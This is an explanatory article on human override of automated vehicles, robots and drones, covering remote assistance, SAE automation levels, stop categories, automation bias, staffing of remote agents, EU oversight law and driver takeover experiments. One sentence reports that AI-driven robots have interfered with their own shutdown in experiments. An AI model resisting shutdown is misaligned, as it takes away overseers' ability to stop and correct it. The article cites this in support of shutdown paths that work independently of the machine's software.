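# Human Intervention and Manual Override in Driverless Vehicles, Delivery Systems and Drones

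## What a human override is and the forms it takes

A human override is any action by which a person replaces, stops or disconnects an automated system's control of a machine. Driverless cars, delivery robots, warehouse machines and drones all allow for it in some way, because their software encounters situations that its designers did not foresee or did not trust it to handle alone. The means of override can be a brake pedal, a red button on a wall, a radio command that cuts a drone's motors, or a room of people who respond to requests for help from cars several states away.

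On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Jaguar robotaxi run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Across the undivided road, a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The car had been right to stop, but the worker answered "No", and that answer set it moving past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident.

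That worker was one of several people who can, in principle, move or stop such a car. A passenger can ask it to stop, though the Jaguar was carrying none. A roadside crew can drive it away. The company's control room can send orders to one car or to the whole fleet. A police officer can signal to it, but the effect is less certain. California has barred Waymo from its freeways since 11 November 2026, and Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that one of the two incidents behind the ban involved highway patrol vehicles. A video of that incident shows a robotaxi trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic.

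Remote operators and roadside crews do not always work together. After traffic cones confused a Waymo car, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, was surprised that nobody had ordered it to stay put so that the roadside crew could take over. He said in Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* that the car, the remote operator and the crew had coordinated poorly. Sometimes the person who gets things moving has no role in operating the vehicle. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who called the police after sitting behind two motionless robotaxis for 50 minutes.

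### From advice to disconnection

Overrides differ in how much control they take from the software, and advice takes the least. A remote worker might see through the car's cameras that a large object in the lane is an empty bag, and tell the car that it can drive over it. Or the worker might supply a new path around roadworks, which the software follows with its own steering and braking. Both examples come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary for the field, usually called J3016. Advice replaces a single decision and leaves the software in control, so it is a borderline case of an override. The software may also reject it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offers one possible explanation for the robotaxis that stood still during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, which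 is that the remote staff could suggest nothing that the cars would accept.

Approval goes a step further, because the machine holds still until a person says yes or no. The prompt in Austin worked this way.

In a takeover, a person steers and brakes, either from the driver's seat or remotely. Designers choose how quickly the software gives up control. SAE International expects driver-assistance features to disengage immediately when the driver asks, but lets the most automated cars delay the handover. A car halfway round a tight curve may wait until the person is steering properly. A car in a high-speed convoy may leave the convoy first, because the gaps between vehicles are too short for a person to react in time.

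In a commanded stop, a person orders the machine to stop and the software determines how. In a car without pedals, for example, a passenger might pull an emergency lever, and the software would then steer the car onto the shoulder or, if there is none, stop it in its path. Disconnection cuts power or physically blocks motion. An emergency stop does this through a channel separate from the machine's ordinary software, so it still works if that software fails. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, for instance, requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

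In all of these forms, the human may be either in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. The difference matters when the person does nothing. If the worker in Michigan had not responded, the Jaguar would presumably have kept waiting, delaying the drivers behind it but not harming the children. If a driver falls asleep while a car is steering itself down a motorway, the car carries on and any error goes uncorrected. However, a wrong decision by a person in the loop can do as much damage as inattention by a person on the loop.

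People often confuse remote assistance with remote driving, since both put a person at a distant screen. In remote assistance the person sends information or advice while the software keeps driving, whereas a remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates in real time. Many writers call remote driving "teleoperation", a word that SAE International avoids because the literature uses it inconsistently. A remote driver can also be near the vehicle. Someone who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself counts as a remote driver, and stops the car by releasing the button.

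The distinction between the two depends on who holds the controls, even if someone else makes the decision that matters. On East Oltorf Street the software did all of the driving, but a person in Michigan determined with one word whether the car passed the bus. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules from April 2026, makes the same distinction but defines assistance slightly more broadly, to include alerting the software that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. The rules require companies that run cars without a driver to describe what triggers a request for help, how fast people respond, and the average and maximum latency between car and assistant. Latency is the delay before an event at the car reaches the operator's screen, or before a command takes effect.

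### Who must step in

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in how they divide the duty to intervene.

At level 2 the software steers and controls speed, and the person must watch the road the whole time and correct the software without being prompted. SAE International's public chart, printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), classes this as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". At level 3 the software does all of the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The person may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control, and the software keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time. SAE calls the state this requires receptivity and compares it to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored it. At level 4 the software must deal with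 its own failures, again under set conditions, and nobody in the car needs to respond. Waymo describes its robotaxis as level 4.

SAE International's levels of driving automation describe design intent. The manufacturer assigns the level, and no test measures it. A driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver under this scheme. The levels therefore specify who is responsible for stepping in, but not whether that person is able to do so.

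Unlike a level 3 car, a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The form it takes may vary with the failure and the surroundings. The car might drive back to its depot or pull off the road, but SAE International also allows it to stop "within its current travel path", which can mean the middle of a live traffic lane.

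In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith objects that this sets no minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. If the condition is whatever state a given system can reach in the circumstances, then a system that can only stop in its lane reaches it every time it stops, and so never fails. But a system that always reaches the condition by itself is, by definition, level 4. This would eliminate level 3, whose textbook example is a car that stops when its driver fails to respond but cannot reliably get to the shoulder.

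Smith splits the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can do in the circumstances, including the limits of its driving software. The *expected* condition is what a working driving system should achieve given the rest of the vehicle and the road. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, stopping in the lane satisfies both. If a deer smashes the sensors, the car may be mechanically fine and the shoulder clear, but the software can no longer detect a path there. Stopping in the lane is then the attainable condition, but it falls short of the expected one. Smith counts that as a failure of the driving system, though perhaps a forgivable one. At minimum, then, a car should end up outside the active lanes unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than its driving software, prevents it.

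The text of J3016 supports Smith. Its discussion of level 3 treats a stop in the lane as a "failure mitigation strategy", which is different from a minimal risk condition, and its passage on the emergency lever also distinguishes reaching that condition from merely stopping in path. In its discussion of level 4, however, a stop in the lane can qualify as a minimal risk condition, so the document uses the term in two senses. Smith concedes that fixing this requires someone to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator falls on.

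This matters for override because a car waiting for a remote worker often waits in the road. Smith argues that if a robotaxi pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the accurate label, since the car needs a person. The Jaguar in Austin would pass that test because any driver should have stopped there. Smith does not know what Waymo's software generally does while it waits. Under the current definition, a company can truthfully report that its car reached a minimal risk condition even while an ambulance is stuck behind it. SAE may soon rename the term "mitigated risk condition", a change that Smith regrets.

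### Ways of stopping a machine

Factory engineers have a more exact vocabulary for stopping. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of the company's robot arms:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then removes the power.
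- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

In a category 0 stop, the arm may swing off its programmed path because each joint brakes independently as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it is still. A category 2 stop leaves the machine ready to move again. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdown in danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. The right category depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine, as Schneider Electric notes.

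Under this scheme, a robotaxi waiting for an answer is in something like a category 2 stop, with its motors powered and its software deciding when to go. That is fine while it waits for a school bus to move on, but much less safe when a roadside worker is about to open the door.

Cutting the power works well for a conveyor belt because friction soon stops the belt and the parcels stay where they are. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* still warns people to keep out of the zone of operation while a machine coasts to a stop.

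A multirotor drone falls when it loses power. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that falls from a height *h* lands after √(2*h*/*g*) seconds at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 metres, the fall takes 3.2 seconds and the drone lands at 31 metres per second, or about 113 kilometres per hour. Even so, some drones carry flight termination systems for cases in which a fall does less harm than continued flight.

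A car on a motorway falls between the two. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a firm but controlled stop at 3 metres per second squared takes ten seconds and 150 metres, and somebody or something has to steer throughout. If the cut also disables the steering and brakes, an empty car has no one to work them by hand. If it disables only the motor, the car rolls to rest in a lane where other vehicles arrive at full speed. The car therefore needs at least a controlled stop, preferably after a change of lane. The International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard (ISO, 2006) already exempts machines in which an emergency stop "would not lessen the risk".

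### The chain behind every override

Any form of override works only if a series of steps succeeds. A person or system has to detect the problem. An alert has to reach someone who can help, and a connection has to carry enough of the scene for that person to understand it. The person then has to decide what to do and do it. Finally, the machine has to respond physically, which takes a car at speed 150 metres.

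In Austin, most steps in the chain worked. The software flagged uncertainty and sent a prompt to a worker in Michigan, the worker answered, and the car acted on the answer. The failure occurred when the worker was interpreting the situation or deciding how to answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which might be the picture on the worker's screen, the wording of the question or the worker's judgement.

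Some overrides skip steps. A worker standing next to a conveyor needs only a button within reach, with no alert or data link. A level 2 driver needs no data link either, but has to notice every problem without a dependable alert. Remote help needs all seven steps (notice, alert, connect, understand, decide, act, respond). If each step succeeds 99 times in 100, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 93 times in 100. But failures are often linked. A power cut, for example, can disrupt the cars' driving and take down the phone network at the same time. Delays also add up across the steps, and a vehicle at motorway speed travels another 30 metres every second.

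The evidence on human override covers this chain a few steps at a time. Simulator experiments measure the time from the alert to the driver's first hand or foot movement, and the findings of crash investigations often depend on whether the person on board noticed anything. Studies of remote operators cover connection and understanding, and stoppages of whole fleets show what happens when too many machines need a decision at once.

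## What theory predicts about people as backup controllers

The main reasons to doubt that people make good backup controllers are older than driverless cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator, and that automation makes the operator worse at the job.

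### The ironies of automation

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The designer did not choose these tasks to suit people's strengths, and may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. In a driverless car, these tasks might include obeying an officer who waves traffic through a red light, or following a lane that roadworks have moved.

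The operator also loses practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially the sense of how hard to act and when, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may be a novice again. If the process starts to swing after a takeover, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control is clumsy. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so a takeover calls for more skill than average.

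Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Driver assistance is probably in a similar position now, since most people who supervise a level 2 car learned to drive without one.

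Even a skilled operator has to know what the system is doing at the moment of takeover. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and half-made decisions, which are more useful than a list of readings. Someone who must take over at once has to act without that preparation.

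Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the controller no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

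Bainbridge's most radical point is that the human monitor has been given "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person can't check its decisions in real time and can only ask whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. The point seems weaker for cars than for chemical plants. A driver can see that the car is heading for a lorry without reproducing the software's calculations, and ordinary driving skill is enough to recognise many errors. However, the error may be visible for only a second or two.

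The ironies also apply unevenly to different kinds of backup. A level 2 driver faces all of them, with long quiet stretches, fading skill and no dependable alert. A remote assistant who answers prompts all day has no vigilance problem in Bainbridge's sense and gets plenty of practice, at least with the common prompts. The assistant's weak point is understanding the situation, because each prompt comes from a scene they were not following.

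Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a fault becomes dangerous and how difficult and expensive it is to shut the system down. If shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. This applies to most warehouse robots and roughly to a robotaxi on a quiet street. An aircraft or drone in flight has to be stabilised instead. If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they are automatic, which takes frequent training on a realistic simulator. Bainbridge also suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. The most successful automated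 systems rarely need a person, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and predicts the direction of effects rather than their size. It gives no figure for how long a driver needs to regain control. It also does not show that people are simply the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes engineers for treating human variability as a liability to remove or control, when training, procedures and automation would rarely work without people who adapt them to the situation. Bainbridge would probably have agreed with much of this, since the 1983 paper concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure but are less effective when they are.

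### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris later tested parts of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions from stored rules, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on and what it implied, took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

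If that is right, telling people to pay attention will not be enough, because a person can watch a screen closely and still process it passively. One possible remedy is to automate less, though that conflicts with the aim of making a car that needs no driver. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels, in which a person and a computer share a control task, as a way to keep the person involved.

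Someone who is formally in the loop can still be "out of the loop", because the phrase describes a state of mind. When a robotaxi waits for a remote assistant's answer, there is a human in the loop, but ten seconds earlier that person may have been looking at a different car in another city.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when a driver notices a stationary fire engine late because the car has not slowed. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a remote assistant approves a bad path because the software drew it on the screen. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that the bias persists after training. The wrong answer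 about the school bus in Austin doesn't clearly fit either type, since the software had stopped the car and the person's answer set it moving.

When danger is rare, even an accurate detector can give mostly false warnings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues of risk and can err by missing a real one or reacting to a false one. Suppose that a warning sounds in 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones, and that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million moments, the 100 dangerous ones set off 99 correct warnings, while the 999,900 safe ones set off 9,999 false warnings, so only about one warning in a hundred is real. People who hear these warnings all day will learn to discount them, but a less sensitive detector would miss more of the real dangers.

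### How many machines one person can back up

Companies save money on remote backup only if one person can cover many machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), gave a simple formula for the limit, which they called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. One robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

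fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The extra 1 is the robot the person is helping while the others run. In remote driving, the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is about one.

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 30 minutes between requests for help and each request takes 20 seconds. One person can then cover 1,800 / 20 + 1 = 91 cars. If the car drives for only 3 minutes between requests and each takes 60 seconds, one person can cover 180 / 60 + 1 = 4. Even with the same cars and staff, a power cut or a street festival could be enough to move a fleet from 91 towards 4.

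Even in good conditions, the formula's figure of 91 cars per agent is a maximum. Reaching it would require each car to ask for help just as the agent becomes free, and real requests bunch up. If the gaps between requests and the lengths of the answers both vary randomly (with exponential distributions, the usual textbook assumption), each car would wait an average of about 2.4 minutes for a 20-second answer from an agent covering 91 cars.

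Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Goodrich split it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan in a form the robot accepts. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. Olsen and Goodrich thought regaining context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. Software can choose which robot comes next, but it may choose badly. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, for example, one with a broken wheel will keep returning to the top of the list when it should be abandoned. Much of the interaction effort is thinking, which is hard to time from outside, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), measured fan-out and calculated the effort from it.

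People who distrust a robot also step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. Bainbridge quoted an older observation that operators left more of the work to a computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If remote staff behave like that, they will add to their own work when they are already busy.

### When many cars need help at once

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. That is roughly 43 cars per agent. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help and for how long. Waymo has not disclosed how often they need it, so the request rates in the following example are invented. Only the numbers of agents and cars are real.

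If every car follows the first pattern on an ordinary day, with a 20-second request after every 30 minutes of driving, each car occupies an agent for 20 seconds out of every 1,820. On average, 3,000 cars then keep 3,000 × 20 / 1,820 ≈ 33 agents busy. If the requests are independent, the number of cars that need help at once will nearly always be between 20 and 50, so 70 agents looks like more than enough, and a car almost never waits.

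Suppose a disruption in one city causes 800 cars to switch to the second pattern, with a 60-second request after every 3 minutes of driving. Serving them without delay would take at least 800 × 60 / 240 = 200 agents. Even if all 70 agents work only on these cars, they can finish just 70 requests a minute.

In an ordinary queueing model, such as one for a call centre with an unlimited public, a queue that receives more work than it can handle grows forever. Here it can't, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. Operations researchers use a finite-population model for this, often called the machine-repair problem because they first applied it to mechanics looking after a fixed set of factory machines. Each car goes round a cycle: it drives for a time *T*, waits for a time *W*, gets help for a time *S* and drives off again. With *N* cars, the number of requests per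 minute is *N* / (*T* + *W* + *S*). With *c* agents who are always busy, the number of answers per minute is *c* / *S*. In a steady state the two are equal, which gives:

*T* + *W* + *S* = *N* × *S* / *c* = 800 × 1 / 70 = 11.4 minutes

Of those 11.4 minutes, the car drives for 3, gets help for 1 and waits for about 7.4. At any moment, about 210 of the 800 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 520 are waiting. The jam would form quickly. If all 800 cars changed pattern at once and sent their requests at random times, about 480 would be stationary after five minutes.

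| | Ordinary day | Disrupted city |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,000 | 800 |
| Driving time between requests | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time to answer a request | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Fan-out | 91 | 4 |
| Average number of agents needed | 33 | 200 |
| Average wait with 70 agents | almost none | 7.4 minutes |

Seventy agents with a fan-out of 4 can cover 280 cars. Beyond that number, every extra car lengthens the wait for all the others. If agents needed 30 seconds per answer instead of 60, the average wait would fall to 2.2 minutes, nearly as short as the 1.7 minutes achieved by doubling the staff.

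The example understates the problem because the other 2,200 cars still need agents. If 25 agents stay with them, the remaining 45 give the disrupted city a cycle of 17.8 minutes and a wait of 13.8 minutes. However, a company could reduce the load by ordering the affected cars to park, calling in more staff or changing the software so that the cars stop requesting help. The example still shows that an average from normal days is a poor guide to capacity when one cause affects hundreds of cars at once, as in San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

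### What an override needs in order to work

These arguments suggest that a working override needs enough time, enough information, authority, spare capacity and a way to stop the machine that does not depend on the software controlling it. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another, so even a control room with unlimited staff is no use against a hazard that arrives in two seconds.

The time available has to cover every step from noticing the problem to the machine's response. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 150 metres for a controlled stop. If an obstacle is 200 metres ahead, the person has 50 metres, or 1.7 seconds, before braking must begin. Braking twice as hard increases that to 4.2 seconds. Remote assistance can't work on that timescale, so the car has to deal with the hazard itself. A person can help once the car has stopped somewhere safe.

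The information given to a backup controller has to include context as well as a picture. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, successful monitoring depends on whether good cues are available and whether the person can detect and interpret them. For example, a single camera frame may show a bus but not its stop arm.

Authority to intervene requires a machine that accepts the order and a workplace where the person feels free to give it, even if the stop proves unnecessary and delays a customer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a stricter account, in which an overseer is effective only with causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (being in a state to act on their own judgement) and fitting intentions (wanting what the role is there to achieve). An exhausted agent might lack self-control,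 and one whose bonus depends on keeping cars moving might lack fitting intentions. Operators can also use their power to override against the company's wishes. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

Spare capacity means that somebody is free when a request comes, and a company that staffs for the average day has very little of it. The queueing example quantifies this problem for cars, but it also affects other kinds of oversight. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, the University of Michigan professor whose work on automation bias came up earlier, says that people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

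Factory emergency stops already meet the last condition, to protect against software failures. An independent stop path may matter even more for machines run by AI, because AI-driven robots have interfered with their own shutdown in reported experiments.

### The legal assumption that people can oversee machines

European law is based on the assumption that people can do this job if the system's maker equips them for it. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. These requirements overlap substantially with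 the five conditions, including those on information and the means to intervene. But the article sets no response time, ratio of people to machines or minimum share of failures that an overseer must catch. It also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which would help only modestly if the bias persists after training.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring or policing. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

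Article 14 will have little direct force over vehicles even then. The Act puts cars and civil aviation, including many drones, in a separate list of products that keep their own safety laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in those products, and Article 14 isn't one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes later rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which should include most warehouse robots, to the same list. For machinery, the Commission has a firmer duty to add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the Act's own, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

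Green's paper is the best-known critique of laws of this kind. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The second is that by relying on this oversight anyway, the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt faulty algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the harm because a human was supposed to be checking. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that evidence supports any proposed human oversight, and then to win approval through democratic public review.

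The policies in the survey concern decisions about people, such as whom to detain or investigate, so the critique applies only partly to vehicles. A wrong risk score may never be discovered, whereas a car that drives past a school bus is recorded on video. Remote staff also often answer narrower questions than a judge does. But the point about responsibility readily applies to vehicles. A company can cite its control room as a safeguard without showing how often its staff answer correctly, and when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on an agent who had a few seconds to respond and a poor picture of the scene.

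One reply to Green is that oversight is a design problem, and that bad oversight is evidence only of bad design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* takes this approach and examines how the user interface can support the people who oversee a system. Bainbridge's alarms, simulators and hands-on shifts belong to the same tradition. Green accepts that better design can help but thinks it has limits, and nothing in Bainbridge suggests that an interface can give a driver back the seconds already lost to a hazard. The two sides still share some ground, because oversight that can be designed can also be tested, and Green wants evidence before deployment. They disagree about who should have to produce that evidence and what happens if the results are poor.

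Such tests are feasible for some kinds of override. A company could slip recorded scenes with known right answers into its agents' ordinary work and count the mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that agents get fewer than one in a hundred wrong, it would need about 300 scenes without an error, which is few for a control room that handles thousands of requests. Staging 300 emergencies for drivers is much harder, because each driver can be surprised only once or twice before learning to expect them. Frequent fake failures could also lead operators to distrust a working system, a problem Bainbridge pointed out.

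## Experiments on drivers taking back control

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take back control, and how well they then drive, in well over a hundred experiments, most of them since 2015. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads or watches a film while the simulated car steers and brakes by itself on a motorway. When the car meets something it cannot handle, such as two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, a tone sounds or the seat vibrates to signal that the volunteer should take over. In some experiments there is no such takeover request, and the volunteer has to notice the problem unaided.

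The equipment records when the volunteer's eyes return to the road, when their hands reach the wheel and when they first steer or brake. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver first steers or brakes. Many laboratories count this as the moment the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, though thresholds vary. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car hits the obstacle or reaches the limit of what its software can do.

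### The average takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A car at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) travels about 78 metres in 2.7 seconds, before braking. Firm braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 84 metres to stop the car.

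A level 3 car should still be driving itself during those 78 metres, but if a level 2 system fails without warning, nobody is in control until the driver reacts.

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average times for drivers to take back control, one for each experimental condition. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Much of this variation comes from how much time the drivers had. In one experiment, people who had to brake at a prominent red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, people took nearly 20 seconds after the car started a 60-second countdown. Across all the studies, drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones.

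Takeover time depends on when drivers choose to take the wheel as well as how quickly they can. Drivers with time to spare sensibly check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average. They add that a very short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because people react fastest when they are about to crash.

Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. Takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average time was longer, with a correlation of 0.82. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, then with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2, about one driver in 2,000 would need more than ten seconds. With a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, about one in 70 would, which is roughly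 thirty times as many for a mean about 50% longer.

The published averages also leave out some of the worst cases. In some experiments a few participants never reacted, so they had no takeover time to include in the average.

### What makes drivers slower or faster

To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table shows the average difference each change made.

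| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
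| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of request each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the rest.

Handheld devices and hands-free visual tasks have strikingly different effects, although both take the driver's eyes off the road. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the wheel than to notice and understand the request, which may explain the difference. Watching a film on a dashboard screen may therefore do less harm than using a handheld phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent.

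The average takeover time is misleadingly short because many participants had practice. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took back control, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A driver who gets a first takeover request after several months of faultless automated motorway driving is more like a participant in the first trial, and probably less prepared, since the participant knows that an experiment is under way.

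Age had no clear effect, even in experiments that compared people in their early twenties with people aged about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may drive more cautiously and get less absorbed in other tasks.

A takeover request needs a sound or a vibration, because a driver who is looking elsewhere can miss a light. Beyond that, Zhang and colleagues expected new alert designs to shorten takeover time only slightly. Requests that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten it, though they might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues thought that training drivers and giving them more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, would help more.

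### Takeovers without time pressure

Most experiments use emergencies, but many real handovers will be routine, as when a car approaches its motorway exit. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a study of these unhurried takeovers, which tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and about 800 metres in the longest. Drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they had the distracting task.

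The slowest driver's time of 25.7 seconds shows how long an ordinary person may take when the request doesn't seem urgent. That driver might have been much quicker in an emergency, so the figure doesn't measure the limits of human ability. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton advised designing for the whole range of times, not only the average.

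Eriksson, Banks and Stanton then checked the simulator against a real road in *Transition to Manual: Comparing Simulator with On-Road Control Transitions* (2017). Twelve drivers used a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on a public motorway, and gave up or resumed control when the car prompted them. They generally resumed control faster than the 26 people in the simulator, but the two sets of times were strongly correlated. This supports using simulators to compare conditions, though the exact times may differ on the road. The study had only twelve drivers and no emergencies, so it can't show whether the same holds when a crash is imminent.

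### From the first touch to steady driving

A driver who has touched the wheel may still not be driving well. Merat, Jamson and colleagues measured how long drivers took to regain steady control in *Transition to Manual: Driver Behaviour When Resuming Control from a Highly Automated Vehicle* (2014). In their simulator, the automation switched itself off either at regular intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. In both cases, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels more than a kilometre.

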